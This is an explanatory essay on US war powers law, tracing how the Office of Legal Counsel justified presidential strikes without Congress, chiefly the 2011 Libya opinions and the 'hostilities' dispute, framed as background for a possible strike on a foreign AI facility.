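# How US executive branch lawyers authorize military force without Congress, and what that means for a strike on a foreign AI facility

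## Who decides whether a president may use force

The US Constitution divides the power to use military force between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to "declare War", to "raise and support Armies" and to "provide and maintain a Navy", as well as control of the money that any operation needs. Article II gives the president the executive power and command of the armed forces. Neither article settles who decides on fighting smaller than a declared war, such as a single night of airstrikes. Presidents have ordered such fighting dozens of times without a vote in Congress, and executive branch lawyers have written opinions explaining why they could. The most important opinions come from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. A president who wanted to bomb a foreign data center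 to stop work on a dangerous AI system would turn to the same lawyers, who would start from those opinions.

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 spent little time on how to divide the power to use force between Congress and the president. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war. James Madison persuaded the others to change this to "declare", so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, finds only one delegate, Pierce Butler of South Carolina, who wanted the president to have the power to start a war. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts replied that he "never expected to hear in a republic" such a motion. Hardly anyone since has doubted that a president may fight off an attack on the country. The dispute is over uses of force between that and full-scale war, which include nearly all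 the modern cases.

A president can claim authority to use force from two sources, as Just Security's *Top Experts' Backgrounder* (2019) explains. One is a statute, usually called an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), in which Congress permits force against an enemy it describes. The 2001 AUMF, passed after the September 11 attacks, permits "necessary and appropriate force" against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks or harbored the people who did. All three branches have also read it to cover associated forces, groups that joined al-Qaeda or the Taliban in the fight. The other source is Article II authority, the president's own constitutional power, which does not require a vote by Congress.

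A president may rely on an AUMF, on Article II, or on both. An AUMF can support years of fighting, but only against the enemy it describes. Article II authority covers any enemy, within limits that Congress sets by statute and limits that OLC itself accepts. OLC's main limit is a two-part test, which requires that the action serve an important national interest and fall short of war in the constitutional sense. In 2014 President Obama's lawyers justified airstrikes on ISIS first under Article II and then under the 2001 AUMF.

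### The War Powers Resolution

In 1973, late in the Vietnam War, Congress tried to set the boundary by statute, passing the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto. Section 2(c), part of the resolution's opening statement of purpose and policy, allows presidents to send forces into hostilities "only pursuant to" a declaration of war, "specific statutory authorization", or "a national emergency created by attack upon the United States", its territories or its armed forces. If binding, this would forbid most of what presidents have since done on Article II authority. Executive branch lawyers treat it instead as a policy statement with no substantive effect. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) took this position, citing a 1973 conference report in which the bill's negotiators wrote that the later sections do not depend on section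 2(c).

The War Powers Resolution's operative duties start in section 3, which says the president "in every possible instance shall consult with Congress" before sending forces into hostilities and must keep consulting until they are out. Congress did not define consultation, and in practice it can be minimal. President Obama invited congressional leaders to the White House on March 18, 2011, and the bombing of Libya started the next day.

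Section 4 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours in three situations: when forces enter hostilities or face imminent involvement in them, when they enter foreign territory, airspace or waters equipped for combat, and when they substantially enlarge a combat force already in a foreign country. The president must state the circumstances, the "constitutional and legislative authority" for the action, and its expected scope and duration. President Trump sent such a letter on March 2, 2026, two days after the war with Iran began, and described it as "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" (ABC News, 2026). Presidents of both parties favor that phrase because it lets them report without conceding that Congress can require them to.

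Only the first of those situations, actual or imminent hostilities, starts the 60-day clock in section 5(b). Sixty days after the report was submitted or due, the president "shall terminate any use of United States Armed Forces" that it covers, so a president cannot avoid the deadline by failing to report. The deadline does not apply if Congress declares war, specifically authorizes the operation, extends the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the country. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying in writing that "unavoidable military necessity" concerning the safety of the troops requires it, but only to withdraw forces, not to continue the campaign. How the section applies depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which Congress did not define. In the summer of 2011, the Obama administration used the lack of a definition to keep bombing Libya past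 the deadline.

Section 5(c) also lets Congress end a war by ordering forces home at any time through a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. A later Supreme Court decision put that power in serious doubt.

Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution bars anyone from inferring permission to use force from a military budget or a treaty. A statute counts as authorization only if it specifically authorizes the use of forces and states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. The 2001 AUMF, as reproduced by Justia, includes that statement. Section 8(d)(2) provides that nothing in the Resolution "shall be construed as granting any authority to the ..." that he would otherwise lack.

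As that last clause shows, the War Powers Resolution does not authorize force, even during the first 60 days. Just Security calls the idea that it does a common misperception. ABC News, for example, described the 60 days as a period in which the president "may freely conduct military operations". If a strike is unconstitutional, the 60-day period does not make it lawful.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) accepts that the War Powers Resolution grants the president no power to use force, but argues that its structure "recognizes and presupposes" a power the president already had. OLC reasons that Congress would have no need to require a report within 48 hours and an end to the fighting within 60 days unless presidents could start fighting on their own. This inference is weaker than it appears, because section 2(c) allows a president to respond to an attack on the United States without a vote,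 and the report and time limit would serve a purpose even if that were the only such case. OLC also relies on section 8(d)(1), in which Congress disclaimed any intent to alter the president's constitutional authority. The same sentence also protects the constitutional authority of Congress, so it cannot settle how much authority either had before the resolution.

Administrations have disagreed about whether the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit binds the president. Nixon called it unconstitutional in his veto message, and a 2001 memo by John Yoo of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which the executive branch later repudiated, suggested the same view. But in 1980 OLC concluded that Congress may, as a general matter, put time limits on fighting it has not authorized, and the Obama administration reaffirmed that position.

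### The lawyers and the golden shield

The attorney general has advised presidents and departments on the law since the Judiciary Act of 1789, and delegates that task to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An assistant attorney general, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, runs the office. T. Elliot Gaiser took the post in August 2025, according to the Federalist Society. According to OLC's *About the Office*, requests for advice come from the president's counsel, agencies and other parts of the Justice Department, and typically concern questions that are unusually hard or on which two agencies disagree.

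Several other lawyers work on a decision to use force. The White House counsel advises the president directly. The National Security Council legal adviser works with the staff who prepare military options for the president. The Defense Department's general counsel advises the people who would carry out the order. The State Department legal adviser mainly addresses international law. Reed Rubinstein, who held that job in April 2026, published the administration's fullest international-law defense of the Iran war almost two months after it began, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*.

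The recipients of OLC's memos give some idea of who requests them. The Libya opinion went to the attorney general, and the opinion on the 2018 Syria strikes went to the White House counsel. The Office of Legal Counsel's *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, a web page of released documents, lists memos to the National Security Council legal adviser on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and on the operation in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Other listed memos went to lawyers at the Pentagon and the CIA.

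*Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) sets out the Office of Legal Counsel's rules for its own work. The agency requesting a formal opinion normally submits a written analysis first. A staff lawyer and a deputy then draft the opinion, a second deputy reviews it, and the head of the office sees it before signature. Military operations seldom allow time for all these steps. The office also gives binding advice orally and by e-mail. It avoids judging past conduct, but it may write an opinion to "confirm or memorialize past advice".

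The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued its written opinions on Libya and Syria after the strikes began. The bombing of Libya began on March 19, 2011, and OLC signed its opinion on April 1. President Trump ordered strikes on Syria on April 13, 2018, and OLC's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) is dated May 31. WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says* reports that Steven Engel, then head of OLC, had given the same advice orally to the White House counsel, Donald McGahn, before the strikes. By contrast, OLC finished the Venezuela memo on December 23, 2025, eleven days before the raid.

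The delay affects how much weight a reader should put on a published opinion. Lawyers who write afterwards know how the operation went. The Libya opinion draws on a speech Obama gave nine days after the first strikes when it explains which national interests were at stake. Outsiders cannot check whether the oral advice was as careful as the written opinion or rested on the same reasons.

*Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?*, from Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, points out that the White House chooses the questions OLC answers and supplies the facts. Under its own rules, OLC must give its best understanding of the law rather than "an advocate's defense" of a plan, but its duties also include helping the president reach lawful goals. Robert Bauer, in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, traces the first commitment to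 the years after Watergate, when the Carter administration wanted the office insulated from political pressure.

Agencies follow OLC's legal views because the attorney general speaks for the president on what the law requires of the executive branch. An executive order from Trump's second term makes this explicit by declaring that the legal views of the president and the attorney general bind all officials. The president can still overrule OLC. If the president cannot fire an agency's head at will, OLC will write an opinion for that agency only if it agrees in writing beforehand to comply. None of this binds Congress or the courts, and Just Security stresses that neither has adopted or endorsed the two-part test.

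An OLC opinion also protects the people who act on it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC under George W. Bush, explains this protection in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. The phrase "golden shield" comes from John Rizzo, a former CIA general counsel, who was describing the opinions that approved the agency's brutal interrogations after September 11. He called them "the Executive Branch's functional equivalent of a Supreme Court opinion".

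Goldsmith gives three reasons why OLC opinions protect officials from prosecution. OLC exercises the president's power to determine the law for the executive branch. Due process bars the government from telling people that an act is legal and then prosecuting them for it, at least if they reasonably relied on the advice. And each administration's Justice Department has an interest in honoring the previous administration's opinions, because officials would otherwise stop trusting its own. The main evidence comes from OLC's opinions on CIA interrogation. Eric Holder had condemned the CIA program before becoming Obama's attorney general, but he still declined to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance.

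This matters to the armed forces because officers must obey their superiors but must refuse a patently illegal order, and Goldsmith argues that an OLC opinion removes that dilemma. The extent of the protection is less certain than its name suggests, because it depends partly on the next administration's restraint. Goldsmith doubts that this restraint will survive Trump's second term in the same form, and he expects Trump to compensate by issuing preemptive pardons on a large scale.

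### Why past practice counts as law

The Supreme Court has decided almost nothing about a president's power to use force alone, so lawyers have little of the precedent they usually rely on to answer constitutional questions. In Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, Goldsmith identifies only one relevant ruling, the Prize Cases, a Civil War decision that a president must meet an invasion with force. He expects the Court to add little.

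The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argues that two centuries of practice have put a "historical gloss" on the Constitution's words, meaning that what presidents did and what Congress tolerated are evidence of how both branches understood their powers. Its Libya opinion lists the bombing of Libya in 1986, the invasion of Panama in 1989, deployments to Somalia, Bosnia and Haiti, and the air war against Yugoslavia in 1999, all without specific prior authorization from Congress. Courts also treat long practice as relevant to disputes between the branches. OLC does concede one limit, saying that the president's independent power exists "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it".

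The office's past opinions carry authority too. Under its 2010 rules, OLC lawyers "ordinarily give great weight" to earlier opinions, and the Libya opinion relies on ones from 1980, 1992, 1994, 1995 and 2004. When OLC approves an operation, later lawyers can cite the operation as an example of presidential practice and the opinion as a precedent. Berman (2021) argues in *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel* that such opinions enlarge the executive's power against Congress as well as describing its view of the law. Goldsmith, who does not oppose the office, writes that each opinion "takes presidential unilateralism to a new place".

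Opponents reply that a president cannot acquire a power by exercising it repeatedly. Ruhl calls this usurpation. If the Constitution gave Congress the decision to go to war, only an amendment can give it to the president. Ruhl also disputes the history. If practice shows what the Constitution means, the practice of the founding generation should count too. George Washington asked Congress for authority to take the offensive against Native American nations in the Northwest. Thomas Jefferson sent ships to the Mediterranean in 1801 after Tripoli declared war, but told Congress that without its sanction he could not go "beyond the line of defense". According to Ruhl, the broad view of Article II became dominant only after the Korean War.

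The gloss argument also has an internal problem, because Justice Felix Frankfurter's 1952 opinion, which supplied the idea, described a practice that Congress had long known about and never questioned. With the War Powers Resolution, Congress strongly appears to have questioned presidents' use of force without its approval. OLC's structural answer is that by limiting how long such force may continue, Congress accepted that presidents may start using it, but this answer has the weakness already described.

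Goldsmith stands between the two camps. He is confident that the framers would not have expected a president to send stealth bombers against another country without Congress's approval, but he does not think their words clearly forbid it. They may have meant Congress's control of the army and the budget to be the main check, and Congress has since built an enormous standing force with few conditions on its use. His colleague Curtis Bradley believes that past practice now supports a president's authority to begin limited engagements without many ground troops. Goldsmith doubts that Congress has truly acquiesced in much beyond self-defense and the protection of Americans abroad, and concludes that no settled constitutional rule exists. The limits are therefore political. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Goldsmith counts Vietnam, Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia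 in 1993 among the rare occasions when Congress and the public reined in a president, and observes that they tend to act only after a disaster.

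## Libya, March 2011: the opinion that set out the two-part test

In 2011 President Obama's lawyers had to explain why he could bomb Libya without a vote in Congress when Libya had not attacked the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued its opinion on April 1, signed by Caroline Krass, the office's principal deputy assistant attorney general. It set out the two-part test in the form that later OLC lawyers inherited. Earlier opinions had touched on both parts, but this was apparently the first to treat them as separate questions, according to *OLC's Meaningless 'National Interests' Test* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2018).

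### From Benghazi to the first strikes

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in mid-February 2011, after uprisings in neighboring Tunisia and Egypt. Gaddafi used the army against the protesters, and by early March he had lost control of much of the east, including Benghazi. On February 26 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1970, which condemned the violence, restricted arms shipments and froze the ruling circle's assets, but did not authorize force. On March 1 the US Senate unanimously urged the Council to consider a no-fly zone, and the Arab League asked for one on March 12.

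By March 17 Gaddafi's troops were preparing to retake Benghazi, and he promised "no mercy and no pity" to anyone there who kept resisting. Later that day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. It allowed member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying Libya. Obama demanded a ceasefire the next day. Gaddafi's forces kept attacking, and on March 19 the United States and its partners began striking Libyan air defenses and military airfields.

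Obama reported to Congress on March 21. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20110321A*, an entry in a database of such reports, records that the only domestic legal basis he cited was his own constitutional authority, and that he did not claim self-defense or give an end date. But he promised that the strikes would be "limited in their nature, duration, and scope" and that other countries would then take over.

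The United States had transferred responsibility for coalition operations to NATO by March 31. Krass signed the opinion, which said the American role would be limited, the next day. The emptywheel blog post *OLC Memo as Time Machine* (2011) drew attention to this timing.

### An important national interest

Under the first part of the test, a president may use force abroad if he could reasonably determine that it serves sufficiently important national interests. This standard is deferential, since Krass had to decide only whether Obama's judgment was reasonable. She found that stability in the Middle East and the credibility of the Security Council were together important enough.

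Krass's argument about stability began with refugees. Gaddafi's attacks were driving Libyans across the borders, and a massacre would send thousands more into Egypt and Tunisia, whose transitions to democracy were fragile. If Gaddafi succeeded, other rulers in the region might also conclude that violence would keep them in power. President Clinton had justified bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 similarly, warning that repression in Kosovo could push refugees into neighboring countries and start a wider European war. The Security Council had also demanded a ceasefire, which Gaddafi had ignored, and she adopted Obama's view that without military action the Council's resolutions would look like "little more than empty words".

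Krass did not claim self-defense. In a footnote she wrote that repelling an attack is "by no means the only basis" on which a president may act without Congress. Obama had said otherwise as a candidate in 2007, when he told the *Boston Globe* that a president could not order an attack alone except to stop "an actual or imminent threat to the nation". Glennon (2011) recalled that statement in *The Cost of Empty Words*. Krass's test also did not require a vital interest, and Glennon noted that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said on television on March 27 that he did not consider Libya one.

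Krass also gave no weight to any American interest in removing Gaddafi, because Obama, though he wanted him gone, had said that making this a military aim "would be a mistake". Bradley and Goldsmith point out that the campaign nevertheless eventually drove him from power.

It is less clear whether preventing a massacre could have justified force on its own. Krass described the danger to civilians at length, but mostly as a cause of refugees and disorder. Robert Chesney, who summarized the opinion for Georgetown Law, could not tell whether OLC meant protecting civilians to be a separate interest. OLC did count preventing a humanitarian catastrophe as an interest when it approved strikes on Syria in 2018.

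The idea that "national interests" can justify a use of force has weak origins. Bradley and Goldsmith trace it to a 1941 opinion by Attorney General Robert Jackson on whether the army could train British pilots. Jackson based his answer on the president's command of the armed forces, then added that presidents could also send troops abroad to protect "American lives or property or American interests". The case did not require that remark. The Justice Department's *Authority to Use United States Military Forces in Somalia* (1992) approved sending troops to protect famine relief from armed gangs. Citing Jackson, OLC wrote in it that a president may commit troops "for the purpose of protecting important national interests". OLC took the national interest in the UN's credibility from a 1950 State Department paper defending President Truman's decision to fight in Korea.

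The Somalia operation was easier to justify than that broad wording suggests. American aid workers and military crews were already in danger there, and OLC placed the protection of Americans "at the core" of the president's power. Congress had also passed a law that year encouraging efforts to secure safe corridors for food. OLC did not consider whether the operation would be a war, and it expressly left the War Powers Resolution aside.

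Later opinions added regional stability to the interests that could justify using force. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995) relied on "preserving peace in the region" and on the credibility of the UN and NATO. Its *Deployment of United States Armed Forces to Haiti* (2004), which Jack Goldsmith wrote as head of the office after Haiti's president fled a rebellion, cited stability and the UN alongside the safety of thousands of Americans living in the country. Like the Somalia opinion, it made no finding about whether the operation was a war. The Bosnia opinion had justified a deployment without relying on danger to Americans, and Krass did the same for a bombing campaign against a government.

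Critics deny that the first part of the test, the national interest, is law. The Cato Institute's *Obama OLC's Bogus Argument* argues that the national interest has no bearing on whether the Constitution lets presidents start nondefensive wars. Bradley and Goldsmith add that OLC has neither the information nor the authority to overrule a president about what the country needs, so this part of the test will hardly ever stop a strike.

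Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, objected most to OLC's argument about the Security Council's credibility. The Senate rejected the League of Nations partly because senators feared that membership would let a president go to war without the House of Representatives. The Americans who negotiated the UN Charter took care to avoid the same objection. Glennon also read a 2008 Supreme Court decision to mean that the Charter has no domestic legal force of its own, so a president cannot carry out a Council resolution as if it were a statute. He accused OLC of reaching the same result by calling the resolution an interest.

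Krass addressed part of this. She wrote that a president does not need a resolution to act and is not obliged to act on one, but may take it into account when he judges American interests. The argument is still somewhat circular, because American diplomats voted for Resolution 1973 and OLC then counted the need to uphold it among the reasons Obama could act without a vote in Congress.

### War in the constitutional sense

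Even an important interest may not be enough for the president to act without Congress if the planned fighting amounts to war in the constitutional sense. Krass called this "one possible constitutionally based limit" and wrote only that such a war "may require" prior approval, so she did not commit OLC to the limit. Whether an operation counts as war in this sense depends on its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration", and no single factor is decisive. She added that the standard "generally will be satisfied only by prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

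Krass considered nature, scope and duration together, without defining them. She noted that Obama planned to use aircraft and missiles, with no ground troops except perhaps for search and rescue, and that he aimed to protect civilians, not to conquer or occupy territory. She also relied on his plan to prepare the way for allies and then step back. She admitted that the risk of sustained conflict might not be negligible, but held that the operation as a whole fell short of war.

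The phrase "nature, scope, and duration" comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994), a letter to four senators from Walter Dellinger, who ran OLC under Clinton. Clinton had ordered up to 20,000 troops to remove Haiti's military rulers and restore its elected government. The rulers agreed to leave after paratroopers had begun loading for the invasion. Dellinger gave three justifications that he said worked in combination: Congress had said in a defense spending law that Clinton need not ask permission if he first made certain findings, which he had done; the deployment complied with the War Powers Resolution; and it was not a war.

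On that last point, Dellinger relied on the consent of Haiti's legitimate government and on the low risk that American troops would meet serious resistance or "suffer or inflict substantial casualties". He also noted that the plan avoided "extreme use of force, as for example preparatory bombardment". He argued that the number of troops did not make it a war, because Clinton was sending so many to discourage anyone from fighting them.

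Little of this was true of Libya. Its government had not consented, Krass pointed to no statute inviting the president to act alone, and bombing was the main part of the operation. Dellinger had given preparatory bombardment as an example of extreme force. Krass read this narrowly, to mean bombing that prepares for a ground invasion. Obama planned no invasion, so under her reading the Libya strikes were not preparatory bombardment.

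The Libya opinion also relied on a finding about Bosnia. In 1995 Office of Legal Counsel lawyers approved sending about 20,000 troops to enforce a peace agreement there. Dellinger conceded that using ground troops was "an essentially different, and more problematic, type of intervention" than using aircraft. Ground troops were more likely to suffer and inflict casualties and harder to withdraw, and deploying them could leave Congress with no real choice. But the warring parties had invited the troops, guaranteed their safety and mostly kept an earlier ceasefire, so he concluded that the deployment was not war "in any sense of the word". Clinton told Congress that he expected the mission to take about a year, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security.

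Krass used Dellinger's worry about ground troops to argue that Libya was an easier case than Bosnia, where sending 20,000 soldiers had not counted as war. The Libya operation was an air campaign with no ground forces, so it avoided the problems of withdrawal that Bosnia had raised. Her comparison leaves out the important fact that the soldiers went to Bosnia to keep a peace both sides had accepted, while the pilots over Libya went to attack.

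To support the bombing itself, Krass cited past military operations rather than any earlier OLC finding. American aircraft had patrolled a no-fly zone over Bosnia for more than two years before the peace agreement. In 1995 they joined a 17-day NATO campaign against hundreds of targets and flew more than 2,300 sorties. In 1999 Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for about two months over Kosovo. Congress had not approved either campaign in advance.

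Kosovo is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) concluded that Congress had authorized the campaign to continue past the 60-day limit by voting emergency money for it on May 21, 1999, within about two months of the first strikes. It does not address whether the bombing was a war. In the Libya opinion, Krass acknowledged that Congress had later ratified the Kosovo campaign, but she still used it to show how much force a president may begin without congressional approval.

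Each operation raised the level of force that the next president could call modest. Haiti involved 20,000 troops, who had an invitation and expected little resistance, and Bosnia involved the same number with some risk of casualties. Kosovo added two months of intensive bombing against a hostile government, and Libya did not look large by comparison. Because OLC compares each new operation with earlier ones, the upper limit can rise easily but has no obvious way of coming down. As far as Glennon knew, OLC had never published an opinion finding a president's use of force illegal, so its lawyers have no such opinion to compare a new operation with. A harsher criticism in Lawfare (2026), a national security law site, called OLC's reliance on its own past opinions "egregious".

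The Korean War is a historical case too large to fit the test. Truman fought it without asking Congress, and it caused more than 142,000 American casualties by the Bosnia opinion's count. Dellinger called Truman's claim of authority the boldest any president had made and declined to rely on it. If practice alone made law, Korea should count as much as Haiti does. OLC's partial answer is that Congress passed the War Powers Resolution with Korea and Vietnam in mind, and so had not accepted wars of that size.

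Opponents say that the exception for small wars has no basis in the Constitution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Operation Odyssey Dawn Constitutional Part II* cites President James Buchanan, who held that Congress's power covered "every species of hostility, however confined or limited". The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) conceded in its 1980 opinion, *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization*, that early in the country's history one could perhaps have argued successfully that the framers meant presidents only to direct wars that Congress had declared and to repel sudden invasions or rebellions.

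OLC's case therefore depends on what presidents did afterwards. The Bosnia opinion counts at least 125 uses of force without express authorization. Glennon replied that nearly all such precedents were minor actions, such as fights with pirates or cattle rustlers. He added that Congress had objected to many of them and had authorized some, including the Barbary Wars. This is a strong objection to the long lists of early incidents, but a weaker one to Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999, which were large, recent operations against organized armies.

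### What Congress had and had not forbidden

Krass's reservation that the president's power exists "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it" also goes back to the Haiti letter. In that letter, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress may regulate deployments "within constitutional limits", but argued that Congress had chosen not to prohibit operations like the one in Haiti. Under Krass's wording, a restriction has to be specific, and "at least" lets a later lawyer argue that some of the power survives even a specific restriction. Krass found no such restriction for Libya, so she did not have to decide whether any of the power would survive one.

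OLC read the War Powers Resolution as assuming that the president already had some power to use force without Congress's approval. Krass took that argument from Dellinger's Haiti letter and also used the resolution's time limit to help define war. She reasoned that by allowing fighting to go on for 60 or 90 days, Congress signaled that its approval matters most for major, prolonged conflicts.

The obvious objection is the disclaimer in section 8(d)(2). Dellinger had answered it in the Bosnia opinion by pointing out that the disclaimer covers only hostilities. It does not mention sending combat-equipped troops where nobody expects fighting, although the resolution requires a report for those deployments too. That was a fair reading for peacekeepers, but it did not answer the objection in Libya, where American forces were attacking from the first hour.

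Glennon rejected OLC's inference from the time limit, arguing that Congress would have written the same words if it had wanted to take no position. Congress may have had the votes in 1973 to limit unauthorized fighting but not to ban it. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser during the Libya campaign, had made a similar argument in a 1994 letter to Dellinger. He wrote that nothing in the resolution authorizes a president to enter hostilities when he "could have gotten advance authorization, but failed to do so". The critics have the better argument on this point, because OLC's inference is hard to reconcile with Congress's instruction on how to interpret the statute.

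OLC has a stronger case for refusing to treat section 2(c)'s short list of occasions for using force as complete. Amar (2011), in *Bomb Away, Mr. President*, noted that the list leaves out protecting American citizens abroad and doesn't use "shall", as ordinary legal commands do. Dellinger had pointed out the same omission in 1994, adding that even the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, accepted a presidential power to rescue Americans. The omission shows that the list is incomplete, but not whether it should have included a bombing campaign to protect foreign civilians.

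### A war that the president expects to be short

The test depends on an operation's "anticipated" size and length, so whether a president needs Congress's approval can depend on his own forecast. Glennon thought the word "limited" could cover almost anything. He wrote that the United States limited its weapons even in the Second World War, when it chose not to use chemical or biological arms against Germany and Japan. By his count, American forces and their partners fired 160 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first round in Libya.

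Forecasts can also be wrong. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that "prolonged operations will not be necessary" in Somalia, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. The intervention ended in a disaster in 1993 that turned Congress and the public against it.

The best defense of relying on a forecast is that a president needs to know before the first strike whether he may order it, and at that stage his lawyers can judge only a plan. Krass based her forecast on Obama's public commitments about ground troops, aims and the handover. But the test includes no procedure for reassessing the operation if the plan fails, and it lets the person who wants to use force supply the forecast. Koh had also objected to this in 1994, writing that the Constitution expects Congress to make "its own determination" of whether a planned deployment amounts to war.

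Goldsmith's view shifted as the campaign went on. In March he thought the strikes were imprudent but constitutional, according to Harvard Law School's *Goldsmith in Slate* (2011). In a later post, *Is the Obama Administration's Original Legal Rationale for the Libya Intervention Still*, he wrote that only ground troops would clearly conflict with Krass's opinion, but that each further week made the mission harder to describe as limited. He suggested that her reasoning might in the end oblige Obama to ask Congress. The operation eventually cost more than $1 billion and involved thousands of flights. The administration's lawyers argued that summer about the 60-day clock instead.

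### Whose risk counts

Krass's general standard measures danger to American personnel. Dellinger's Haiti letter had also counted the casualties that American troops might inflict. Krass quoted his words when she described that case, but she left those casualties out of her standard. The omission matters most for air power, because a campaign can kill many people abroad while the pilots stay out of range. The more one-sided such a campaign is, the less it looks like war under her standard. Bradley and Goldsmith conclude that the second part of the test places very little constraint on the drones, missiles and manned airstrikes that modern presidents prefer. Goldsmith still read the standard this way in February 2026, when The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced his comments on the attack on Iran, in which he stressed that "only" prolonged and substantial engagements meet it.

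Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar, offers the fullest defense of counting American lives first. The Constitution requires Congress to renew funding for the army every two years but sets no such limit for the navy. Amar argues that the framers saw armies as the greater danger to American lives and liberty, and that aircraft resemble ships in this respect. He also argues that Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to stop presidents from exposing Americans to another Vietnam without its approval, and that Libya posed no such threat. He accepts that foreign lives were at stake, but thinks the president, as the country's chief diplomat, is better placed than Congress to respond to world opinion about them.

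This explains why Congress might worry less about an air war, but it does not show that an air war falls short of being a war, and it covers only the risk to American service members. Glennon conceded that few troops and low expected casualties strengthen a president's case, but noted that OLC had ignored civilians. The United States bombed Libya in 1986, and in 1988 Gaddafi's government blew up an airliner over Scotland, killing 270 people, 189 of them American. Krass set out the benefits of intervening but did not discuss retaliation, a civil war or the Libyan civilians the bombing might kill.

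### Time to ask

Both men thought it mattered whether Obama could have asked Congress first. Amar treated Libya as an emergency, like President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962. Congress was in session, but he argued that a vote in early March would have made the United States look eager to fight and made it harder to win Arab support. By the time the Arab League and the Security Council had acted, a massacre seemed imminent.

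Glennon answered that the crisis was easy to foresee, because the Security Council had debated it for five weeks. That overstates the interval, since Resolutions 1970 and 1973 were 19 days apart, but the Senate did have time to pass a resolution about Libya on March 1. Congress could also have authorized force on the condition that the Security Council approved it first, which would have addressed much of Amar's diplomatic concern.

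Amar's defense is narrower than OLC's. He holds that "only Congress can decide whether to initiate a war of choice" when there is time to deliberate without harming vital interests, though he allows presidents small actions unlikely to lead to full-scale war. Krass mentioned the need for speed as one reason presidents have power over military force, but she did not make it part of the test, so having months to consult Congress doesn't make either part harder to satisfy.

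## Libya, summer 2011: bombing that was said not to be hostilities

President Obama reported the Libya campaign to Congress on March 21, 2011, so the 60-day clock ran out on May 20, while American forces were still attacking. By April 4 they had moved into a supporting role, mainly refueling allied aircraft and supplying intelligence, but American warplanes kept bombing air defenses, and from April 23 American drones fired missiles at Gaddafi's forces. *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel* (Morrison 2011) cites a *New York Times* count of about 60 strikes by warplanes and 30 by drones, or slightly more than one a day, between the handover to NATO and late June.

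In a letter to Congress on May 20, Obama called American support crucial to the campaign and said he would welcome a vote in favor of it. He did not mention the War Powers Resolution or its deadline. The administration gave its legal explanation only on June 15, in less than a paragraph of a longer report on Libya. It claimed the operation complied with the resolution because American forces were not engaged in the kind of "hostilities" that the time limit covers.

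### Why the argument came down to one word

Obama had few other ways to continue the operation past the deadline. Congress had made clear that it would not authorize it in time. Clinton's lawyers had found authorization for the Kosovo campaign in an emergency spending law, but Obama had no comparable vote. The 30-day extension covers only a withdrawal, and Obama intended to keep fighting.

President Obama could have called the time limit unconstitutional, as Nixon had. But the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had largely given up that argument in 1980. Its lawyers reasoned that the extra 30 days left the president enough flexibility "under any scenarios we can hypothesize". They wrote that the limit's practical effect was to make the president persuade Congress that the fighting should continue, and that they could not say this burden intruded unconstitutionally on presidential power. OLC kept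 this position in 1993, with the small reservation that the limit would be constitutional "in most circumstances", as Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) recounts.

As a candidate in 2007, Obama had also told the *Boston Globe* that he would not claim a constitutional power to deploy troops against an express limit set by Congress. His administration kept to that position in public. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that "we are not challenging the constitutionality of the resolution". In reply to a written question from Senator Richard Lugar, Koh (2011) confirmed in *Questions for the Record* that the 1980 opinion still reflected the executive branch's views. Because the administration accepted that the limit was valid, it could keep bombing only if the limit did not apply.

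### Two definitions of hostilities

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", but the House Foreign Affairs Committee explained the word in its 1973 report. The drafters changed "armed conflict" to "hostilities" because they considered the new word "somewhat broader in scope". The committee meant it to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", provided there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Under this definition, American forces in Libya were plainly in hostilities.

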